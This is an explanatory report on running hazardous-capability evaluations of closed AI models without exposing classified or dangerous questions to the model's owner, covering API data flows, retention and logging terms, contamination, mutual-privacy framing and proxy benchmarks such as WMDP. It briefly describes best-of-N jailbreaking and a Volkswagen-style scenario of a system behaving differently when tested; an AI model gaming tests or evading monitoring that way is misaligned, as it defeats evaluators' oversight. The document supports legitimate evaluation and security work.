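# Testing AI models on hazardous material without revealing it to the model's owner

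## Why a hazardous test exposes its contents to the model's owner

Testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities means finding out whether it could help someone build a weapon, break into computer systems or do comparable harm. The model owner is the company that built the model and holds its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Owners do much of this testing themselves, but outsiders do some of it. An evaluator is an outside party that designs and runs such a test, and may be a government institute, a nonprofit or a contractor.

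To find out whether a model has dangerous knowledge, an evaluator generally has to ask it for some. Many of these questions are hazardous prompts, which are test inputs that the law makes secret or whose text would help someone cause harm if it leaked. The leading commercial models run on computers that the models' owners control, so the evaluator has to send the owner any hazardous prompt used in the test.

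Governments run some of the largest evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts the UK's AI Security Institute at over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, well ahead of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, had still completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) argues that public bodies should be directly involved in tests that bear on national security and use sensitive information, roughly as they are in aviation and nuclear energy. But this arrangement gives the most dangerous questions to the evaluators who are least free to share them.

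### How a prompt reaches the owner

An evaluator normally sends prompts to a closed model through an API, an interface to a model that runs on its owner's computers. The evaluator's program encrypts the question and sends it over the internet. The owner's server decrypts it on arrival, since an ordinary language model cannot compute on encrypted text. The server splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts them into numbers and passes the numbers through the model's weights to generate a reply one token at a time. It encrypts the reply and sends it back. While the server processes them, the question and the reply are both readable in the memory of machines that the owner runs or rents.

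Testing a model through its owner's API gives the owner the prompts in plain text, as Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals*. Encrypting the connection protects the prompts from eavesdroppers, but the owner can still read them. The owner's retention rules affect only how long it keeps the prompts after receiving them.

Most outside evaluators can send prompts to a model and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning, but cannot look inside the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access. Deeper access would allow better tests, and the paper argues for more of it. Black-box access is technically enough for a plain question-and-answer test, but it gives the evaluator's secrets to the model's owner.

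An evaluator could keep its test hidden from the model's owner by running it on its own machines with a copy of the weights. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, whose owner has published the weights, but owners of closed models almost always refuse to share them. The commercial reason is that whoever copies the weights has the model, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites estimates that training a leading model cost on the order of tens of millions of dollars. There is also a safety argument for refusing, since an evaluator's copy would give thieves another place to steal the weights from. Many of the safeguards that stop a model from answering dangerous requests are in the weights, so a thief could remove them and redistribute an unrestricted version, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns. The *International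 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no known, publicly confirmed case of weight theft as of December 2025, though it does point to other security breaches at leading AI companies.

Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's unprotected weights so that it could keep a test secret. Some evaluators do get weights for other purposes, such as studying a model's internal activity, but they tend to have close ties to the owner.

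### What a test gives away

An agency might hold 200 secret biology questions, written by experts with access to classified information, and need to find out before a closed model is released whether it can answer them. Two hundred is high but realistic. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a private bioweapons test of 33 questions that Anthropic used on its Claude Opus 4 model. The biology tests in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), whose participants had to agree not to share the questions, had between 40 and 60 questions.

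One of the agency's questions, with placeholders for the hazardous details, might read: "While carrying out [procedure A] on [organism B], a technician runs into [problem C]. What should the technician change?" The agency scores the model's reply against a reference answer, "[correction D]". The scoring rule gives a full point for [correction D] and half a point for [partial correction E]. Because a model's replies vary between attempts, the agency asks each question ten times, for a total of 2,000 prompts and 2,000 replies.

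A reader learns from the prompt alone that [procedure A] is sensible to attempt on [organism B], and roughly where it goes wrong. If the agency uses multiple choice, the prompt also contains [correction D], unlabelled among the wrong options.

Exposing the reference answers is worse, because they turn a list of questions into a manual. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) observes that publishing a conventional test on bioterrorism with its correct answers would amount to publishing an "FAQ" on the subject. The agency can keep the answers to itself by scoring the replies on its own computers, but many evaluators have a second language model do the scoring. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the UK's AI Security Institute does this, giving the grading model a rubric that sets out what a fully or partly correct answer must contain. If the grading model also runs on a company's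 servers, that company receives the rubric. A good rubric may well reveal more than the reference answer, since it separates the essential parts from the incidental ones and lists acceptable alternatives.

The agency may also want to keep its attack methods secret. Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to draw harmful behaviour out of it, often with a jailbreak, which is wording that gets a model past its safeguards. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists exposing such methods as a hazard of red-teaming, because revealing a little-known technique can speed up misuse. The agency might therefore hide a jailbreak from the model's owner, but only the owner can repair the model.

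The replies can be more dangerous than anything the agency sent. Evaluators who want to measure a model's full capabilities ask for a version that does not refuse, and NIST reports that developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. Although the agency's experts chose every word of the 200 questions, nobody has vetted the 2,000 replies. Any of them might contain a complete and correct procedure, and the owner's machines hold each one before the agency does. Not having the answer key limits what the owner can learn, but if the model gives the same reply nine times out of ten, the owner has fairly good evidence that it is right.

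The mere fact that someone asked a question can also be sensitive. The industry body Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* advises companies that publish a sample question to black out details such as the specific virus, which implies that the name alone can be sensitive. For a government agency, the pattern across questions matters too. The AI Security Institute tries to build its tests around particular pathways to harm, and working those out often requires highly sensitive information about the pathways and the people who might follow them. Anyone with all 200 questions could infer what the agency is worried about and what it knows. The institute uses code names for each main AI company and each pre-release testing exercise, so it guards even the existence of a test. Customer records can reveal that a test exists even if no prompt leaks. TechRadar's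 *I’m a cybersecurity professional* describes a breach at one of OpenAI's analytics suppliers that exposed the names and email addresses of some API users.

### Who could come to hold it

The first people who might see a hazardous test are the owner's staff. Engineers maintain the servers, and reviewers look into conversations that seem to break the rules, as a question about [organism B] quite likely would. In some testing programmes, the staff are supposed to receive everything. OpenAI has its outside red-teamers write up their findings, commonly as pairs of prompts and replies. Ahmad and colleagues describe how the company uses those prompts as seeds for new automated tests, with GPT-4 generating further examples. That is sensible for material about misleading images, for example, but an agency with classified questions could not agree to it.

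Owners often rent their computers from a cloud provider. Trask and colleagues write that, in theory, a compute provider can see all the data on its machines. They present this as a possibility that a careful evaluator has to plan for, without accusing any provider of looking.

Intruders are a real risk. Between July and November 2026 a team led by HD Moore of the security firm Dragos sent nearly two million prompts containing unique fake passwords, keys and web addresses to AI services, then watched for anyone using them. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that the team found signs of break-ins at three or more companies that host AI models. In the worst case intruders took a couple of hundred fake cloud-computing keys, tried some within hours and made tens of thousands of requests with them. Resellers of AI services could also read and keep customers'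 prompts using standard logging tools. Some customers had chosen zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts and outputs after processing, but the promise did not always hold. According to *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers*, someone opened test links several days after the team had sent them under that setting.

The experiment does not show that every provider leaks, and an agency dealing directly with a large owner would at least avoid the resellers. But the agency would have more trouble detecting theft than Moore's team did. A thief who uses a stolen key can be detected, whereas the agency might never find out that someone had copied its question about [organism B].

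Logs can also leak without a break-in, including logs that nobody needed to keep. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that researchers discovered more than 144,000 chat logs that 302.ai, a middleman between users and the big models, had left in publicly accessible storage. The logs included prompts, replies and timestamps. There is no evidence that anyone malicious found them before the researchers did.

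The test's contents can also reach a future model. If the owner trains on its logs, the next model learns from the agency's questions and the replies to them. This entry of test material into a model's training data is called contamination. It makes later scores unreliable, and it can happen by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that examined 31 models and found strong evidence of leaked test material in roughly half. Most of those tests were presumably harmless, but a model trained on a hazardous test might also learn the material well enough to repeat it to anyone who asks.

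### Containing a hazard and keeping a test unseen

Two different aims have been running side by side here. Containment means keeping dangerous or classified text away from people who could misuse it or who may not lawfully read it. Keeping a test unseen means making sure that the score reflects what the model can do in general, and that nobody has prepared the model for these particular questions. Bucknall and colleagues list both as reasons for evaluators to guard their question sets, and Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, likewise separate data that is secret for national security from the worry about companies "teaching to the test". (They add a commercial motive: a private auditor's questions are its stock in trade.)

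A question may need to stay secret to preserve its value as a test item even if it is harmless, or to prevent harm even if it is no longer useful for testing. ARC-AGI is a set of abstract puzzles that nobody could use to hurt anyone. Its makers still tested OpenAI's o3 model only on what they call a semi-private set and held back the fully private one. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of keeping questions out of the owner's logs when the owner runs the API. By contrast, a biology question that the agency has permanently retired has no value left as a test item but is as dangerous as it was before.

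So a measure that works for one aim may do little for the other. Suppose the owner promises never to train on the agency's logs, and keeps the promise. The agency can then reuse its 200 questions next year and trust that contamination hasn't affected the scores. The promise also prevents one kind of leak, in which a future model repeats the material to the public. But the prompts and replies are still on the owner's disks, where an employee can read them and an intruder can copy them.

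The owner might assign the test to a few employees with security clearances, which could satisfy the secrecy laws. But those employees would still know all 200 questions, and their company would still control the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare the risk of cheating to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars recognised the official test from cues such as steering and speed, and changed how the emission controls behaved when no test was under way. They note that cheating would be easier for an AI company, because it usually knows when a test is happening and never gives up control of the system. An evaluator may therefore want to hide its methods and scoring measures as well as the questions.

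A small leak also does less damage when the aim is to prevent contamination than when it is containment. If ten of the 200 questions end up in a training set, correct answers to those ten can raise the model's score by at most five percentage points, and the agency can drop them. With containment, a single leaked question may be the one that matters, and the agency can't recall it. Reed and colleagues rely on much the same difference when they recommend that companies publish one sample question from each private test. A single example does little harm where contamination is the concern, but they accept that the company may have to redact part of it first if the content is dangerous.

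Containment is the harder aim, and it has no standard solution. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how to run sensitive evaluations without leaking classified data among its open research questions. It suggests guarantees of deletion, or testing on government hardware in secure facilities.

### What each side wants to learn and to hide

The agency cannot simply demand that the owner solve the problem, because the owner has secrets too. Bucknall and colleagues describe this conflict using sets. I_M is all the information the model owner, M, has, and I_E is all the information the evaluator, E, has; the two sets may overlap. Each party wants to keep part of its information, P_M or P_E, private from the other. The owner therefore wants P_M ∩ I_E to be empty, and the evaluator wants P_E ∩ I_M to be empty. For the evaluation to go ahead, the evaluator also requires R_E, a subset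 of I_M, from the owner, and the owner requires R_M, a subset of I_E, from the evaluator. They define information broadly to include access to models and datasets, and assurances about how the other party will behave, as well as facts.

P_M ∩ R_E is then what the owner hides and the evaluator needs, and P_E ∩ R_M is what the evaluator hides and the owner needs. If either set has anything in it, there is a privacy problem. If both do, there is a mutual privacy problem. (The paper's sentence explaining P_M ∩ R_E in words swaps the two parties, but the symbols are clear.) For the agency and its 200 questions, the sets look roughly like this:

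| | Needs from the other side | Wants to hide |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency (E)** | R_E: replies from a version of the model without safeguards; proof of which version it is testing, and whether the public will get the same one | P_E: the questions, reference answers, scoring rules, attack methods and replies; the list of topics |
| **Owner (M)** | R_M: assurance that the agency stays within the agreed limits and protects whatever it receives | P_M: the weights; the model's design, training methods and training data; how its safeguards work; any version without safeguards |

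The agency needs the version of the model without safeguards to see what the model can do at its most helpful, but the owner would prefer to give as few people as possible access to that version.

The intersection P_E ∩ R_M takes more thought, because the owner may not want to read 200 questions about [organism B]. It wants assurance that the agency is keeping to the agreement, and the easiest way to check is to watch what the agency sends. Bucknall and colleagues identify this as the way an owner with no interest in the questions might end up reading them. Some also argue that owners should see tests so that they can help improve them. But the formalism slightly understates the difficulty, because it is based on what each party wants or requires. In an API test, even an owner with no interest in the questions receives them, because its computers cannot run the test without them.

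The agency can also worsen the conflict by trying to protect itself. It does not need the weights to send prompts through the API. But if it insists on running the model on its own machines, R_E includes the weights, which the owner guards most closely.

An arrangement provides mutual privacy if it protects each party's secrets from the other. Governments have begun to pay for research into such arrangements. In March 2026, CAISI signed an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for computing on data its holders cannot share, to study evaluations in which the data, the model or the test must stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists national security among the possible reasons for confidentiality, along with intellectual property and data protection.

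Until such protection is in routine use, bargaining power largely determines whose secrets are at risk. Bucknall and colleagues noted in 2025 that outside evaluations rested on voluntary agreements, so an owner who disliked an evaluator's terms could refuse them without penalty. As a result, evaluators usually had to protect the owner's secrets strictly but got little more than the owner's word that their own would be safe. Bucknall and colleagues also warned that a badly drafted legal duty to submit to evaluation could reverse this imbalance and put the model's security at risk.

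## What the model owner can see when tests run through its API

Bucknall and colleagues note that an evaluator testing a model through its owner's API has much the same access as a paying customer, though it may get higher rate limits, cheaper credits or permission to fine-tune the model on its own data. Owners don't publish the exact terms they give evaluators. The best available guide is what they tell their business customers, since an evaluator presumably gets the same terms unless it negotiates better ones.

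### One question's route through the owner's machines

One of the agency's 200 questions, about [procedure A] on [organism B], leaves the agency's computer encrypted, and the first machine able to decrypt it may not belong to the model's owner. For requests to its dedicated US and European addresses, OpenAI has Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for other companies, decrypt the connection inside the chosen region. The agency can choose the region where its question is decrypted, but both Cloudflare's and OpenAI's machines then handle the text.

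Automated classifiers check the question, and later the reply, for signs of misuse. No person has to see the text at this stage, but the classifiers create a record. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero data retention. If the results show that one account sent hundreds of prompts resembling weapons work, they may expose a test that the agency had hidden behind a code name, even if they don't include the prompts themselves.

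As the model then processes the question, the server often caches (keeps for reuse) numbers that the model computes, to avoid repeating work when later prompts begin with the same text. An agency that asks every question ten times would therefore use the cache often. OpenAI may hold these numbers, encrypted, on the machine that computed them for up to 24 hours, even under zero data retention. Google also caches by default, and for some models it writes the cached numbers to disk. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists caching among several features that a customer has to switch off or avoid if it wants Google to store nothing.

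After sending the reply, the owner normally logs the question, the reply and the classifiers' output, and its staff may be able to read the log. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can by default read logged conversations with its most capable models. If a classifier flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and the system records each access in a log that they cannot alter. At Google, authorised employees look at flagged text and confirm or correct the classifier's decision. So the first person at the company to read the question about [organism B] would probably be a content reviewer, who is unlikely to have a security clearance.

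### How long the copies last

OpenAI keeps its logs for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets the same limit for text sent through its API, and Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives 55 days for the Gemini API. Google has separate rules for Google Cloud, where it rents out its own models and other companies'. For most of its own models there, it logs prompts for abuse monitoring only if a classifier finds something suspicious.

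Zero data retention shortens these periods, but a customer has to apply for it. OpenAI approves customers individually, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* tells them to ask its sales team. The main terms, as of late 2026, are:

| Service | Ordinary text | Text that a classifier flags | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days; not logged under zero data retention | Longer if needed to prevent harm; under zero data retention, kept only in special cases | Zero data retention possible, but OpenAI can withdraw it for particular customers and models |
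| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days; not stored under zero data retention | Up to 2 years, even under zero data retention | At least 30 days; zero data retention only with Anthropic's express permission |
| Google's Gemini API | 55 days | 55 days, and staff may read it | 55 days |
| Google Cloud | Not logged for abuse monitoring | Up to 90 days, unless the customer has a master agreement | Up to 30 days for designated models |

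Zero data retention is least reliable for flagged text, which the agency most wants deleted. Anthropic can keep a flagged prompt and its reply for up to two years, even if the customer has a zero-data-retention agreement. Its standard terms also allow it to keep the classifiers' scores for up to seven years. The customer's own encryption keys do not protect Google Cloud's 90-day log.

OpenAI's terms give flagged content more protection. Under zero data retention, OpenAI normally keeps this content out of its logs, except for images that may show child sexual abuse. But it can place a customer under "Safety Retention", after giving written notice, if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep flagged text and have people read it. An account that sends hundreds of questions about [organism B] seems an obvious candidate, unless OpenAI already knows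 who is behind it.

The owners have a reason for these exceptions. Someone planning an attack would want zero data retention at least as much as the agency does, and the classifier cannot distinguish that person from a government biologist. A company that deleted every suspicious prompt would have little evidence to act on.

The agency can also lose the protection of zero data retention by using a feature it doesn't cover. With 2,000 prompts to send, the agency might use a batch service, which accepts many requests at once and returns the replies later. Zero data retention doesn't cover batches at Anthropic, which stores them for 29 days, or at OpenAI, which stores them until someone deletes them. It doesn't cover OpenAI's tool for running evaluations either. If a customer with zero data retention sends an ineligible request, Anthropic lets it through and treats it as the customer's choice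 to step outside the agreement.

These terms deal more easily with contamination. All three companies promise not to train their general models on business customers' prompts without permission. But Google's Gemini API terms let it use logged text to train the models that enforce its policies. The agency might approve of this, since those models are meant to recognise dangerous requests, but its questions would then be in another dataset.

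### Stricter rules for the most capable models

In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention as an ordinary option for its strongest models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires data to be kept for at least 30 days for models whose capabilities create elevated risk if misused. By November the list had six entries, three versions each of Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. If an organisation without data retention sends a prompt to Fable 5, the API returns an error.

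Anthropic argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Its example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through. Any single attempt might not look alarming, but a classifier that can compare stored prompts has a better chance of noticing the pattern. The agency's test would look much like this kind of attack, because it makes ten attempts at each of 200 dangerous questions.

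A model's owner may still receive test prompts when the tester rents the model from a cloud company. Anthropic says data retained on Amazon's and Google's clouds stays in the cloud provider's environment, but Google's terms for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 require customers to enable sharing of prompts and replies with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a similar setting under which it retains data and shares it with the model's maker, and some models are unavailable without it. An agency that uses a cloud provider to avoid the owner could therefore have its questions held by both.

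OpenAI has tried to get the same safety benefit without keeping the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing in August, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. The customer keeps its prompts and replies on storage it controls. OpenAI's automated systems examine related conversations together. If they find a pattern of misuse, they send OpenAI only a category and a severity level, and its staff still do not see the text. In another version, OpenAI stores the text encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

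This would be a real improvement for the agency, which would control the lasting copy and could delete it itself. But OpenAI's computers would still have to process the question in readable form, and the agency would have to rely on OpenAI's description of what those computers do. The signal also reveals the category of the agency's questions, which the agency may not want anyone outside to know.

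Anthropic is introducing its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in phases from autumn 2026, which would also let customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Until it is ready, Anthropic is offering some customers temporary zero data retention with the Fable models for "their own internal business applications". A government bioweapons test doesn't obviously fit that description, and the offer excludes Mythos.

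Google has also begun logging more of what customers send to powerful models. Google Cloud logs every prompt and reply for models it designates "Advanced AI", including Fable, Mythos and several of OpenAI's GPT families, unless the model's maker has approved an exemption. For a version of Gemini 4 with looser cybersecurity limits, Google may keep logs for 30 days inside the customer's environment. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from human review of those logs.

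These lists cover models that at least some customers can already use. For a test before release, the owner and the tester agree on their own terms, and the public rules mostly indicate what the owner is likely to ask for.

### When a court overrides deletion

A court order may prevent a model owner from deleting prompts as it intended. In 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve logs for a copyright case in which the *New York Times* was a plaintiff. OpenAI told customers that the newspaper's demand covered ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted and API text that OpenAI would normally delete within 30 days. The order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had not stored their text.

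OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve logs ended as of 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the logs it had already set aside, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that a district judge later upheld an order for OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million anonymised conversations. These came from consumer accounts, although eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* notes that the publishers' early requests also included API logs.

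None of this indicates that the publishers received an evaluator's prompts. The court also restricted who could read the logs, partly through an "attorneys' eyes only" designation. But if an agency sent its questions on ordinary terms that summer, OpenAI could have kept them long after the promised deletion date because of the lawsuit over newspaper articles. Removing names would not have helped much, because the danger is in the text of the prompts.

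### What a contract adds

An evaluator with some bargaining power can ask for better terms than the published ones. A non-disclosure agreement could limit which employees may read the prompts, forbid using them for anything except running the test, set a date for deleting them and require the company to report a breach quickly. Contract terms can affect how a company handles prompts. By default, Google Cloud exempts customers with a master agreement from its 90-day logging of flagged prompts, but not customers on the standard online terms.

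The agency could also ask for a dedicated account that the classifiers ignore, or whose alerts go only to named staff. This differs from asking for a model without safeguards, because an owner could supply a model that answers everything and still log each answer. The owner might well be more inclined to log the answers of such a model.

But a contract mainly provides remedies after a breach. A company that loses a trade secret can sue for its losses, but damages would do little for the agency once [correction D] has reached someone who can use it. A private agreement also can't give an uncleared reviewer the right to read classified text, so the government would have to clear that person or keep the text away from them.

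Much of the current work on evaluator agreements aims to protect the model's owner. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on 39 experts to sort the security risks of outside evaluation into seven categories, including model theft, stolen login details and access that continues after a test has ended. They match these with technical, procedural and contractual controls and assign responsibility for each to the developer, the evaluator or both. The categories mainly cover the risks of letting an evaluator in, so an agency that wants to keep its questions from the owner would have to negotiate its own clauses.

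### Why the evaluator cannot verify deletion

Even if the owner promises not to store the agency's questions, the agency cannot tell from its end of the connection whether the owner keeps that promise. The agency would receive the same reply if the owner's server had copied the question to a disk.

To verify that the model's owner had deleted a test question, the agency's staff would have to establish that no copy remained anywhere. They could visit the data centre and confirm that a particular log was empty, but the question might still be in a backup, an error report or an engineer's test file.

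Anthropic's record of each reviewer's access is more useful than a promise alone. It could deter a curious employee, and some customers can get audit logs of access to their data. But the record covers only access through the approved route, on a system Anthropic built and runs. The record is good evidence about the staff if the agency already trusts the company.

Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify zero data retention, and they found it unclear whether owners apply it to outside evaluations. They suggest an API's operator might one day use cryptography to prove that it is not logging a test, but in 2025 they knew of no work that attempted this. Some hosted services give customers firmer evidence by using secure enclaves, which are parts of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read.

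An evaluator therefore has to decide how far to trust the owner. Trust can be reasonable, since a large AI company has a reputation to protect and would gain little from keeping an agency's biology questions. But the agency has to trust the company's competence as well as its honesty, because as long as a copy of the questions exists, a subcontractor could leak it or an intruder could steal it.

### Suspended accounts and safe harbours

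A tester can also lose access to the service for running a hazardous test. Google may contact a Gemini API customer about suspicious use, limit or suspend its access, and, for serious violations, permanently close its access to the API and other Google services. The customer can appeal, but an agency that did so would probably have to explain what it was asking and why, which would reveal more than the prompts alone did. OpenAI's private system raises a similar problem, because a customer who disputes a decision can choose to share the relevant text with the company and may find it hard to win without doing so.

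Registering the agency's account with the owner beforehand should keep the agency from losing it during the test, but it also lets the owner give that account a different model or a better-behaved one. An agency that poses as an ordinary customer avoids special treatment, but it is subject to the ordinary retention terms and has a good chance of losing its account halfway through. It would also be testing the public version of the model, with its safeguards.

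A legal safe harbour protects the tester but does not hide the test from the model's owner. Bucknall and colleagues, citing 2024 work by Longpre and others, describe it as a defined area in which evaluators can break the usual terms of use without fear of punishment. This protection matters most to independent researchers, who may have no contract with the owner and little money for lawyers. However, it may encourage the owner to read the prompts to check that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits.

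European law gives some evaluators a stronger legal position. Article 92(2) of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, and the second draft of the accompanying code of practice for general-purpose AI included external evaluation among its measures. Keeping the questions secret, however, would also require a rule about what the owner may do with an evaluator's inputs. Even a ban on storing or analysing them without permission would share the main weaknesses of zero data retention, though it would give an evaluator grounds for complaint that did not depend on its bargaining power.

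### Planning for leakage

The makers of the ARC-AGI puzzles expected some leakage when they created their semi-private set. They don't publish its puzzles, but they warn that the set "suffers from a risk of leakage" because they have exposed it to commercial APIs. Anyone reading a model's score on it can take that risk into account.

This arrangement limits the damage if an owner logs the semi-private puzzles and trains on them, because the owner still has not seen the fully private set. However, the makers have to write two sets of comparable difficulty and cannot give a hosted model their best-protected test. They may also need to replace the semi-private set as more companies' servers process it.

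The agency could copy this for its less dangerous material by sending 50 questions this year and holding back 150. If scores on the 50 later rose suspiciously, it could retire them and send another batch. Holding back some hazardous prompts reduces the number exposed but doesn't protect the ones the agency sends.

### Tests that suit this route

Testing through the owner's API is good enough when a leak would spoil a score without helping anyone cause harm, as with puzzles, general science questions and most programming tasks. For these, a contractual ban on training on the questions and a reserve of unused ones are probably more useful than an elaborate deletion scheme. The API also suits red-teaming when the evaluator plans to give the owner its prompts anyway so that the owner can fix the model.

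Some questions are moderately sensitive, but a determined person could find most of their contents elsewhere. An evaluator might reasonably send these under zero data retention with a written exemption from flagging, after checking that zero data retention covers every feature it uses. Storage controlled by the evaluator would be better still, where the owner offers it. In either case, the evaluator should assume that some copies will survive and consider whether that would be acceptable.

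The law forbids uncleared people to read the agency's 200 questions, and some of the questions would be dangerous no matter who had them. Even under the strictest terms that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google publishes, the company's machines must read every question.

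## Changing the questions so that less hazardous material is sent

The agency can also change the questions it sends and leave the computers as they are. If a question is harmless, it matters little who reads it or how long a copy survives. But the agency must still be able to tell from the replies whether the model could help with the dangerous version.

### Proxy questions

A proxy question tests harmless knowledge that usually accompanies dangerous knowledge. The agency might replace its question about [procedure A] on [organism B] with one about the same procedure on [organism H], a harmless relative. A model that can find the fault in one experiment can probably find it in the other, and an employee of the model's owner who reads the question learns little beyond what is in a textbook.

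The best-known collection is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. The public release has 3,668 questions, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). Before WMDP, most tests of hazardous knowledge were private, so outside researchers had few they could use.

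The question writers, academics and technical consultants, wrote questions that came close to the dangerous material but stopped short of it. In biology they asked about precursors, such as published research on enhanced pathogens, which overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to develop new ones. In chemistry a single topic can include both innocent and alarming questions, so they collected questions near the boundary between the two. For cyberweapons, which need several components working together, they asked about the components separately.

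Experts then flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the project immediately dropped it. Biology and chemistry raised the most concern, so two more experts judged each question in those subjects. Outside lawyers helped check the collection against US export controls. Li and colleagues also deliberately limited the number of questions on some subjects. They added no more on how an attacker might release a pandemic agent, and they say that some areas of dual-use biology can't even be listed in public. WMDP therefore gives the weakest coverage to the subjects that an agency with classified questions probably cares about most.

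The filtering removed 122 biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept private to test whether the published ones were a good proxy. They tested two open-weight models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, on both sets, and each model scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones. They then applied unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge. Zephyr's score on the public biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and its score on the private questions fell with it.

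The unlearning result is weaker evidence than it looks. The same treatment cut Zephyr's score on an ordinary virology exam from 52.4% to 22.9%, so it seems to have removed most of the model's knowledge of virology. Its score on the private questions would then have fallen whether or not the public ones were a good proxy. The scores before unlearning are more informative, but they come from only two models, neither a leading commercial one.

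The agency could still copy the method. It would run its 200 real questions and a larger set of proxies on open-weight models on its own computers, where no owner can see them. It would then send the closed model only the proxies whose scores best tracked the scores on the real questions. But the closed model may be stronger than any model the agency used to choose the proxies, and the agency can't check that the proxy scores still track the real ones without sending the real questions.

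### What a proxy score predicts

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score on their proxy benchmark probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. They treat a high score as weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, because the model may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of building a weapon.

Few capable models now get a low score. GPT-4 reached 81.6% on the biology questions in the original paper, and *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) puts two open-weight models, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b, at about 86%. Since anyone can download those two models, a similar score from a new closed model is very weak evidence that it poses extra danger. Developers still use the benchmark, with caveats. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) includes all 408 chemistry questions but warns that higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate an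 operational chemical-weapons capability.

Some of the high scores may also be partly due to the format. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) were concerned that models might exploit shortcuts in multiple-choice questions, so in *Deep Ignorance* they made a more robust subset of the biology test and a fill-in version of some questions.

Their main experiment also weakens the case that a low score means a model is safe. They trained models from scratch on text with dual-use biology filtered out. The models did badly on the proxy questions, as intended, but could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool would. A low score therefore shows only that a model is safe when working from memory, and an attacker's model can probably search the web. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, similarly cautions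 that a reduced WMDP score does not show that the hazardous capability has been robustly removed.

It is harder to determine whether a model that does well on written questions can also help a person carry out a task. Researchers call this help uplift, meaning how much more people can achieve with a model than with, say, an ordinary internet search. Two studies published in February 2026 measured uplift in novices and got very different results.

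*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* gave 57 novices written and computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with models also beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The models working alone often outperformed the novices who used them.

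*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week study of 153 novices in a real laboratory. The tasks were proxies for the steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, and used a harmless virus carrying a gene for a fluorescent protein. Of the participants with language models, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, against 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked answers don't explain the result.

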